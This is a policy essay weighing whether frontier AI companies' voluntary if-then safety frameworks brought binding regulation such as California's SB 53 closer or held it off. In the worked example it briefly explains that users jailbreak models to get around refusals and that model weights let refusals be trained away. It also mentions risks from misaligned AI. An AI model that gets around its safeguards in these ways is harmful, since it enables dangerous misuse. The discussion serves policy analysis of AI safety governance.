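# Did voluntary if-then commitments by AI developers bring binding regulation closer or hold it off?

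## What the commitments are and what the dispute is about

An if-then commitment is an AI company's promise that, if a future model has a specified dangerous capability, the company will delay its deployment or development until specified safeguards are in place. Since 2023, some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published such commitments in documents called safety frameworks. These include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

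The companies made these if-then commitments voluntarily and can rewrite or withdraw them, whereas a public authority can enforce binding regulation with penalties or orders. The dispute is over whether the commitments made binding regulation more likely, earlier or better (the stepping-stone claim) or less likely, later or weaker (the substitute claim).

### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky set out a detailed example of an if-then commitment in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He was already an advocate of such commitments. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea and argue for it in public.

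Karnofsky's example is a model that could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make one, and even fewer also want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely, over chat, with photos and video. A model that could do the same would give all its users access to that help. Karnofsky thought that the best models of 2024 probably couldn't do this, and that nobody could say when a later one would.

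The "if" part names a tripwire capability, one whose appearance triggers the safeguards. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky gave rough numbers in his notes. The person might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent.

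The "then" part requires two safeguards. The company may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and it may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Neither safeguard is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often "jailbreak" them by finding patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Even if a company prevented all jailbreaks, anyone who had the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

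If the company cannot manage both, it should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice that probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear, because once the model exists it can be stolen.

The main difficulty is finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model chemistry and biology questions, which is closer to what most testers were doing in 2024. A model that fails questions much easier than the real task would probably be a poor weapons adviser, but passing them does not show that it would be a good one. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, with the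 safeguards due once tests suggest the tripwire is near.

Something like this happened in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review that began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models after their tests could no longer rule out that the models could help someone make a biological weapon, though none of the three had shown that its model could.

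Real frameworks were less tidy than the example, and they differed most in the "then" part. Under OpenAI's framework as of mid-2024, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible mitigations, but it would decide case by case which mitigations applied to which level. If the mitigations were not ready in time, it would halt deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", a much weaker commitment than a promise to stop.

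METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the organisation's general proposal of September 2023, included an escape clause for a careful company whose rivals carried on regardless. The company could continue scaling if it judged the risk from others' progress unacceptably high, but it first had to exhaust the alternatives, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

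### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish if-then commitments. Version 1.0 of its RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, and Anthropic (2023) called it a "public commitment" about catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR, then called ARC Evals, posted its proposal a week later. But Anthropic's chief executive credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organisation at the time, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), given on 1 November at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. In the speech, he also described each of Anthropic's safety levels as having an "if-then" structure.

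OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", before the end of 2023. By August 2024, when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, there were three such frameworks, the third from Google DeepMind.

By then governments had become involved. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the large American developers alongside Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

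*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, closely follows the if-then pattern. Each company pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it would keep risks below them, and publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. The thresholds were to be precise enough for someone to assess whether a model had breached them. The pledge included no penalty, and a company could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

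Most of the frameworks date from after Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of those companies were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were not on the list about ten months after the deadline.

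The figure of twelve also overstates how many companies made full if-then commitments. By METR's count, nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has none. The frameworks also differ in their response to the highest level of risk, according to the next full edition of the safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Meta undertakes to stop development at that level, while NVIDIA's highest risk score leads to a detailed assessment that an independent committee, such as the company's ethics committee, must approve.

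### Three outcomes that the dispute runs together

People who argue about whether the commitments helped or hurt regulation are often talking about different things. Some mean whether and when a binding rule passed, others mean how much the rule requires of developers, and others mean whether an authority can enforce it. A legislature can pass an early law that requires very little, or a strict one that no agency has the staff or information to apply.

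California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. If legislators found this easy to pass because the largest developers already had such documents, so that compliance would cost them little and opposition would be hard to justify, then the commitments brought the law forward. But SB 53 also lets the developer choose the thresholds. If the legislature would otherwise have set them itself, the commitments also made the law weaker. Both sides of the dispute could then be right, one about the law's timing and the other about its contents.

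Once a statute obliges a company to comply with its own framework, breaking a promise in that framework breaks the law. This is a real improvement on a voluntary pledge, but a smaller one if nobody can tell when the company has broken the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments vague enough that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. A state lawyer trying to prove a violation would face the same difficulty.

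Building a law on company frameworks doesn't automatically lead to any of this. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the EU AI Act, also lets developers define their own risk tiers, but it requires that the tiers be measurable and that at least one lie beyond what the model has already reached.

### Why nobody can settle it by observation

Both claims compare what happened from 2023 to 2026 with what would have happened if no company had published a framework. Nobody can observe that alternative, and most of what did happen fits either claim. For example, when SB 1047, a more demanding Californian bill, failed in 2024, one side could say that it would never have got so far without the companies' example, and the other could say that it would have passed if nobody had been able to point to the companies' promises.

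Politics may also have prompted the commitments, since a company that expects regulation has its own reasons to write a framework first. By October 2023, when Anthropic had only just published its framework, METR could already cite a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary discussing "responsible scaling".

The remaining evidence is indirect, and the most accessible kind is the reasons people gave at the time. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* provides a small example. The outlet asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The ministry appears to have answered a question about law by pointing to a voluntary pledge. But its press office was also avoiding the question, and the reply hardly shows that the ministry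 would have legislated without the pledge.

Statements by the designers of the commitments need similar care. METR wrote that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". But it edited that paragraph on 26 October 2023, a month after publication, because readers had worried that it would seem to say the opposite. Six days later Amodei also told the Bletchley summit that RSPs were no substitute for regulation. Both may have meant it from the start, but METR, at least, spelled out its position under criticism, so the statement is weaker evidence about the original purpose than it looks when quoted without a date.

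Shared text is stronger evidence of influence, because drafters who use the vocabulary and structure of the company frameworks in a statute have probably read them. It is better evidence about what shaped a law's contents than about whether the law would have passed anyway. The resemblance may also come from a common source. The Seoul text already called for thresholds, mitigations and a published framework, so a company document and a law, both from 2025, could look alike because both followed Seoul.

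Timing is much more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, when METR could find only three frameworks to compare. The nine later frameworks therefore cannot explain why the Act exists, although they could have influenced the EU's 2025 Code of Practice. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies announced over half of the twelve frameworks in 2025. The Seoul deadline, the EU code and SB 53 all came that year, so some companies may have been keeping a promise while others were preparing for laws they expected.

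Comparing jurisdictions is probably the best test available. The same companies made the same promises to the whole world, but the EU, California, the UK and the US federal government then took different approaches to regulation. This is evidence against the commitments having had one strong effect everywhere, whether bringing regulation closer or holding it off. The comparison cannot isolate their effect in any single place, because these governments differ in their politics, legal powers and dependence on the AI industry, and because the frameworks already existed when each government was deciding whether to legislate.

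## The case that the commitments were a step toward law

The people who designed if-then commitments argued early on that they would help governments regulate AI. They first made this argument in METR's original proposal in September 2023. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the proposal's intellectual content, defended it that October. The argument appeared again in Amodei's speech at Bletchley Park, Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment and, in October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*.

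Amodei told the summit that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped that companies would improve on each other's policies while governments used the best parts to build testing and auditing regimes. He didn't want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly wrong in places.

A year later Anthropic repeated the line about a prototype and described the law it wanted. Companies would have to publish RSP-like policies and risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and there would be some way to verify what they published. Since a company could comply with a very weak policy, Anthropic thought the law should also push companies to write effective ones, but it was unsure how. A regulator might list the threats every policy must address and leave the details to companies, or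 set the standards itself. Anthropic also wanted simple, narrow rules and asked governments to act within eighteen months.

Most of these people had a stake in the answer. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the models in question. Karnofsky disclosed in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025. Evan Hubinger, who made a similar case in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but a company that presents its voluntary policy as a step toward regulation gets credit for wanting regulation whether or not any follows. Its own statements are therefore weak evidence that the policy had that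 effect.

The argument combines at least seven mechanisms. Three are about what governments would learn or gain from the commitments, and four are about politics.

### What governments would gain

**Testing procedures before anyone mandates them.** In 2023, nobody knew which tests developers should run, how often to run them, or which safeguards each dangerous capability called for. A legislature that wanted to require if-then commitments would have had to decide all of this. METR argued that developers should try procedures first because they can rewrite a policy quickly. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and companies would sort out the practical problems by following them. METR's text already described RSPs as a testbed for later rules before the October edit.

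In his December 2024 article, Karnofsky contrasted AI with nuclear power and drugs. The US nuclear regulator can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core, and the Food and Drug Administration generally requires studies of a drug's effect on chosen measures of health. AI has nothing comparable, and Karnofsky thought that reaching that level of maturity could take decades. He compared the commitments to a "minimum viable product", a first version that a software company releases to learn from its faults. Governments find it much harder to work this way, because each change to a law is a new political fight and an agency is hard to get rid of once it exists.

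By February 2026 the experiment had shown Anthropic that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this didn't establish whether they had reached those levels, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. If a legislature had written similar thresholds into a statute in 2023, it would probably have run into the same problem, with courts involved. I take this as support for testing such thresholds before legislating, although it gives legislators only a warning and not a procedure they can adopt.

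To learn from the commitments as a prototype for law, lawmakers also have to be able to see the results. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that neither the public nor lawmakers could verify whether any AI company was following its policy or how its tests had turned out. Lawmakers therefore had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them.

Legislators want to know whether a rule would seriously harm the companies it applies to, and voluntary commitments could help show them. Christiano thought RSPs would provide information about existing practice that could inform or justify regulation. Anthropic cited its first year with an RSP as evidence, saying it was convinced that companies could comply with RSPs and remain competitive.

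Amodei spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, and one of his co-founders spent half of theirs. Several teams, including security, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3, the company's next level of safeguards. But no Anthropic model had triggered ASL-3 by October 2024. The company had shown that it could write a policy, run the tests and keep selling its models, but not that it could do so with the expensive safeguards that formed the "then" part of its policy in force. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and judged the following February that it had managed them at reasonable cost.

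This kind of evidence exists only for safeguards that developers have tried. To judge whether an untried safeguard is affordable, legislators have little besides the developers' own estimates.

A regulator that wants to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs staff who know how to run such tests, and in 2023 very few people did. METR hoped the commitments would create this expertise inside companies, giving regulators and standards bodies practices to start from and "people to hire". In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky put more weight on people outside the companies. He thought the commitments' long-run success would probably depend on whether enough qualified external auditors emerged.

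This is plausible, but it is the least developed part of the case. Its proponents did not explain why experienced testers would leave AI companies for government jobs, or how an agency staffed largely by former employees would stay independent of the companies it oversaw.

### How the politics would change

A legislator who proposes that companies stop developing a dangerous model sounds less extreme if those companies have already published the conditions under which they would stop. Christiano argued that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) build momentum behind the idea that serious precautions can be necessary, and that a public policy gives critics something specific to attack and improve. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that they needed to prepare for a pause at all, since they could revise the conditions later.

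Hubinger also argued that policy wins build political capital. American presidents who get bills through Congress find the next ones easier to pass, he wrote, because success makes people look influential. He therefore thought AI safety advocates should take early wins, even if the first policies had acknowledged gaps.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, it could put its own safeguards in place and then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened, because it was too uncertain about whether models had crossed the thresholds to make a strong public case. The commitments may have made precaution more respectable, but they mostly did not create the alarm that was supposed to move governments.

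Christiano also saw a danger in the name "responsible scaling". He thought it reasonable to object that a private company imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not being "responsible", and he worried that the name could give a false sense of security. If it did, the same document could make both a future pause and carrying on in the meantime look legitimate, which is close to what critics later argued.

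Companies often oppose regulation because of its cost, so a company whose voluntary commitments already cover what a bill requires has less reason to oppose it. Suppose a bill requires testing and paperwork that would cost a developer $10 million a year, and the developer already spends $8 million a year on the same work under its own policy. The bill would then add only $2 million a year to its costs.

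Karnofsky stated this case most clearly in his 2026 retrospective, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The original idea, he wrote, was that regulators would find it easier, both politically and practically, to require a safeguard that many developers had already adopted or agreed was important. Hubinger thought the promises themselves would also be easier to get from companies, because the strictest conditions apply only to future models and companies give up possible future value more readily than value they already have.

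One problem with this argument is that, besides any financial cost, a law takes away a company's freedom to stop following its voluntary policy. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* presents this as an advantage, since companies could no longer withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful. But a company that values its freedom to change course might keep its policy and still fight the law.

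Voluntary commitments lower the cost of complying with a later law only where it requires things companies already do. Companies still bear the full cost of anything beyond current practice, and presumably oppose it as hard as they would have anyway. This mechanism should therefore help a modest law pass early but do little to help a strict one pass at all.

A developer that keeps a commitment to delay a model for safety reasons loses ground to rivals that don't delay, which gives it a reason to want the law to impose the same delay on them. Hubinger argued that when 80 percent of the players in an industry have committed to safety standards and the other 20 percent are "charging ahead recklessly", governments are good at dealing with the problem because the solution is obvious. He also called voluntary commitments one of the most historically effective ways to shape regulation, but gave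 no example of an industry where this had happened.

Anthropic used this reasoning when it endorsed SB 53. It warned that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The law would make disclosure mandatory for all the large developers.

A company at a disadvantage has a real incentive to seek a law that binds its rivals, but it can also weaken its own commitment. That is easier, since Anthropic could change its original policy with its board's approval and a published notice, whereas binding a rival takes a legislature. A company will prefer the law only if abandoning its promise would be embarrassing enough, or if its leaders care enough about the promise for its own sake. METR's escape clause was partly an attempt to deal with this problem. It required a developer to lobby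 for regulation before using the clause, but the company itself would judge whether it had lobbied hard enough.

In 2023 some people wanted an immediate moratorium on AI development, and others thought it was too early to worry. METR designed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to appeal to both groups. If dangerous capabilities were about to appear, the tests required by the policies would find them and development would stop. If they were decades away, developers would run some tests and otherwise carry on as before.

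Karnofsky saw a conditional pause as a compromise that could help bring about regulation. In October 2023 he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly the current path. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause enforced by regulation. But many people thought such risks were far-fetched, manageable, or less important than keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He thought all of them could support a conditional pause, and that a broad coalition could more easily get well-designed regulation.

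People who agree on a voluntary commitment may not agree on a law. Someone who expects a model never to reach the threshold can accept the commitment because it requires almost nothing until then. The same person may well object to a statute, which requires reports and lawyers from the first day and carries the possibility of fines. The compromise also relies on tests that both sides trust. When the results are as ambiguous as Anthropic found them to be for biology, the worried side can say that the model has reached the threshold while the other side denies it, which returns them to their original disagreement.

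### Karnofsky's timeline

Karnofsky's September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gave an example of how voluntary commitments might become law. He offered it as an illustration, not a forecast, but it is specific enough to compare with what happened.

For the first one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish voluntary commitments, while those that already had them learned which procedures were practical. Attention would then shift, between about September 2025 and September 2026, to formal industry standards and third-party audits. Once the practices were mature enough for formal standards, which he thought might "imaginably" take as little as about two years, policymakers could base regulation on the commitments that had worked. That puts the earliest regulation at around September 2026.

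Law came sooner than in Karnofsky's example. The EU AI Act was already in force when he wrote the primer. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about a year after the primer and a year before the earliest date in the example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and by that February Anthropic could also point to New York's RAISE Act.

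California passed SB 53 without waiting for the standards and audits that were supposed to come before regulation in Karnofsky's sequence. The law leaves most of a framework's contents to the developer, so it is closer to an interim measure Karnofsky suggested in December 2024 than to the regulation at the end of that sequence. The interim measure would compel companies to publish risk management practices with certain broad qualities but let them fill in the details. In his 2026 retrospective, Karnofsky judged that regulation requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or pauses, was still not close.

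The early date is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The frameworks may have worked faster than Karnofsky expected, or legislators may have needed them less than he thought, since California acted before the practices had matured.

The result for Anthropic's own deadline is also mixed. The deadline, eighteen months from October 2024, fell in April 2026, and California had a law by then. But Anthropic had called federal legislation the ideal outcome and state law a backstop, and in February 2026 it reported that discussions of AI safety had not yet gained meaningful traction at the federal level.

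### The authors' own doubts

None of these people claimed that voluntary commitments would be enough. Karnofsky warned in his primer that nobody should expect the commitments to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities". He added that powerful models would get cheaper to build, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them followed the same rules. He wanted governments to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He also warned that if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough by then to contain them.

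Christiano believed that RSPs would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had "significant reservations" about them if he had thought they made it harder. He acknowledged that he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression that people who knew more about policy broadly agreed with him. He had mostly seen people propose voluntary RSPs when the likely alternative was less action.

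Much of the dispute depends on that last observation. A voluntary commitment could do real harm by displacing a bill that might have passed, but it has no law to displace if the alternative is nothing at all. Christiano may have been right about the conversations he was in, but those were largely about what companies should do, so we can infer little from them about a legislature considering a bill.

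In October 2023, Karnofsky considered whether the commitments could hold back regulation. Governments might see them as sufficient and decline to regulate, or they might write them into law and go no further. He thought the risk was fairly low. If there was strong political support for going beyond what companies wanted, he reasoned, legislators would treat the industry's commitments as a minimum. Without that support, industry standards that included conditional pauses would still be much better than nothing.

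Karnofsky's answer works if the commitments don't affect political support. But critics claim that they reduce it by persuading legislators that the companies have the problem under control. Karnofsky considers worlds where support is strong and where it is weak, but says little about how a promise might move us from one to the other. I think this is the biggest gap in the stepping-stone case, and only evidence about how legislators reacted can fill it.

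### What we should see if the claim is true

If the commitments brought law closer, the laws should reuse their structure. A law would reuse the substance of an if-then commitment if it tied a named capability to required safeguards and required a delay when those safeguards weren't ready. A requirement to publish a safety framework reuses only the outward form. That alone would not settle whether the commitments brought binding regulation closer or held it off, since they could have led to an earlier law, a weaker one, or both.

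If the commitments were a step toward law, legislators should also have cited them as a reason to act, and there is some evidence of this in California. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. This closely matches Hubinger's 80 and 20 percent. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described it in a California State Senate press release as codifying voluntary commitments to "establish a level playing field".

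A bill's author has good reason to make it sound modest, especially after losing with a more demanding one the year before. But if that pitch worked, it worked because the commitments had lowered the cost the bill would add, so they still deserve some credit. The most useful testimony would come from people who opposed SB 1047, supported SB 53, and gave the existing frameworks as their reason. Legislators citing the same frameworks as a reason to vote against a bill would be evidence that the commitments held regulation off.

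Finally, if the commitments were a step toward law, companies that adopted them would be expected to support binding bills more often than companies that didn't. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is evidence for this, but it is only one company, and the one with the closest ties to the argument. The bill also required little new from Anthropic, which described much of the framework it wrote to comply as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. Support from a developer for a bill requiring safeguards it had not yet adopted would be much better evidence, because ease of compliance could not explain it.

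## The case that the commitments were safety-washing and a substitute for law

Critics have made three charges against if-then commitments, often all at once. The first is safety-washing, meaning that the commitments made companies look safer than they were. The second is that the commitments substituted for law by taking away the pressure to pass it. The third is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. On this charge, the commitments let companies write the terms of any law that came.

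Many of the critics belonged to the same AI safety community as the people they criticised. Some wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful models immediately, and they thought a conditional pause competed with that demand. These critics would find almost any voluntary policy inadequate, so their verdicts on particular frameworks are less informative than their accounts of how a promise might affect politics.

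### Looking safer than they were

Siméon Campos wrote the most detailed of these early critiques while working on AI standards in European and international bodies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), posted on 25 October 2023, he compared the policies with how other dangerous industries handle risk.

Ordinary risk management starts with deciding how likely and how severe a risk can acceptably be. The organisation then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk and reduces it until it falls below the limit. It monitors the risks and reports them to the people exposed. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. An organisation that can't show it is below its limit has failed, even if no accident has happened.

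RSPs start from a capability instead. One of METR's examples was a model that could guide people through making a bioweapon, so that most people with any life sciences degree could do about as well as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model helped only 10 percent of those graduates. Answering that requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic had also written that a model at its ASL-3 level was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. That could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, so if a model did prove able to survive, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

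A company could therefore follow its policy fully, expose the public to a risk that nobody had measured, and call this "responsible scaling". Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. Their answers were several times above 1 percent and went as high as 5 percent. He wrote that even at 1 percent, "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name. An informal poll of acquaintances is very weak evidence of the real risk, but his complaint about the name doesn't depend on it, and Christiano partly agreed with him about the name.

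Campos also attacked METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause" because it lets a careful company carry on in order to protect the world from careless ones. He argued that no company thinks of itself as careless, so OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would all say they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. The clause does require the company to tell the authorities what it is doing, but he argued that if the authorities were alert enough to act on that information, the company would probably not need the clause.

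Both sides agreed that nobody could yet measure the risk as engineers do for a reactor. Karnofsky took this as a reason to begin with rough commitments and improve them. Campos thought that not knowing was itself the failure, and pointed out that the nuclear industry had started estimating the probability of rare accidents in the 1970s, when it still understood them poorly. Their underlying disagreement was about who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime. An RSP is lenient if developers must show that a model is safe before building it, but if governments must first show that the model is dangerous, an RSP requires more of developers than the law did in 2023.

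Better evidence of safety-washing emerged in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the project, and that he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier developer to slow down much unilaterally. Yet Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing under stated conditions, and one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. A defender of the change replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

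The commenter's memory is hard to check, but the 2023 policy and METR's escape clause are both public. Many people read the commitment to pause more literally than Karnofsky did. That difference in interpretation could have made Anthropic look safer than it was, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

However, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, credits the policy with making the company's models harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts that the company would have managed it without something like the RSP. If he is right, the charge of safety-washing is fair against the promise to pause but not against the policy as a whole.

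### How a promise could displace a law

A legislator who thinks companies will stop before their models become dangerous has less reason to spend time on a bill. A critic who replied to Christiano's defence of RSPs made this argument, saying that RSPs created a perception of safety and distracted from policies that would prevent harm. Campos expected companies to push weak RSPs on policymakers, who would struggle to tell them from ambitious ones. Both have levels, tests and safeguards, and they differ in details that nobody has quantified. Weak RSPs would also be more appealing, because they appear to offer safety without slowing progress.

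Testing can also lower the sense of urgency. Leicht's *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* lists the "normalization of inaction" among the threats to the role of evaluations in AI policy. If companies keep publishing worrying test results and releasing the models anyway, officials may come to treat such results as routine.

METR made its edit about regulation the day after Campos posted, though it did not say which readers had prompted the change. Readers had also feared that METR would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable one. The new text described RSPs as a first step companies could take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers", and said voluntary commitments would probably not contain the risks.

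Campos went much further, proposing that every RSP open by saying that governments should not implement it as public policy, and then point to another document describing rules that would be sufficient. METR could hardly agree to the first part without giving up the stepping-stone claim, because it hoped that regulators would learn from RSPs and reuse what worked. It could warn that RSPs were not enough, but a company could still show legislators an RSP and leave the warning out.

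Commitments also give lobbyists a good argument against a safety bill, which is that companies already do what it would require. A sympathetic legislator can repeat the argument and vote no without seeming indifferent to the danger. Economists have modelled firms in other industries that regulate themselves to head off legislation.

If a developer's voluntary commitments already cover $8 million of the $10 million of work that a bill requires, the bill adds only $2 million to its costs, which makes the law easier to accept. But the developer can also tell legislators that four-fifths of the bill is redundant. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the company wanted a law to begin with.

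### The campaign against "responsible scaling"

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture and one of about 100 people invited, accused powerful technology companies of trying to "capture" the meeting. He believed heads of government were about to agree on a style of regulation that would let companies continue developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked (Stacey and Milmo, *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears*, 2023).

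His objection was partly to the vocabulary. The term "responsible scaling" assumes that companies will keep scaling and leaves open only how. In an essay attacking supporters of RSPs, Leahy and Gabe, a co-author who gave only that name, complained that Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. METR had likewise called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe wrote that when they called for a halt, people told them there was an acceptable way to continue. They said that Christiano's RSPs were "being used to safety-wash scaling".

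They also accused people of lying if they privately wanted a halt but publicly backed RSPs. A commenter objected that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This answers the accusation of lying well, at least for people who admit to wanting $20 when asked. It is a weaker answer to the worry about politics, because if everyone who wants $20 asks for $15, legislators will take $15 to be the most that anyone reasonable wants.

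Control AI, a group formed that October, took the campaign to London. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another campaign group, reports that Control AI cited a poll, conducted with YouGov, in which 60 percent of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The poll suggests that the British public would have accepted far stricter measures than RSPs. But it is weak evidence of how much people cared, and the group that cited it was campaigning for the same conclusion.

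Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that the campaign succeeded. It reports that the prime minister refused to use the term "responsible scaling" even when asked directly, and that the group ensured the summit's communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies. Control AI is judging its own work here, and the term's absence does not show that the campaign was responsible.

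Critics had succeeded in displacing the term, but six months later in Seoul, sixteen companies promised most of what METR had proposed. Campos had suggested renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that nobody would mistake them for enough. The Seoul pledge was called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its title dropped "scaling", as he had wanted, but also left out "voluntary", so a casual reader could not tell from it that the companies were free to abandon the pledge.

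### Hubinger's reply and the disputed alternative

Evan Hubinger welcomed campaigns for a pause because they built public support for regulation, but he complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* that the campaigners lacked a coherent policy to go with that support. He saw RSPs as a concrete policy and thought enacting good ones was basically necessary as a first step.

Hubinger replied to Campos within hours, agreeing that existing RSPs were insufficient but frustrated that nearly the whole post was about this. He thought the important question was whether writing RSPs into policy would make better regulation easier or harder to pass later, which Campos had covered in one short paragraph. Hubinger thought they disagreed about how much time there was. If very dangerous AI was about to arrive, legislators would never get to revise a weak first law, but he expected new opportunities to legislate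 "in rapid succession" as AI's economic impact grew.

Events have supported Hubinger on that narrow point. California passed SB 53 a year after SB 1047 failed, so one defeat did not rule out a later law. But his argument depends on later laws building on earlier ones, and SB 53 required less than SB 1047 would have. Campos had also asked for an example, from any industry, of a weak voluntary framework becoming ambitious within five years. He could think of fields such as aviation where standards had risen over decades, after repeated crashes, but Hubinger's reply gave no faster example.

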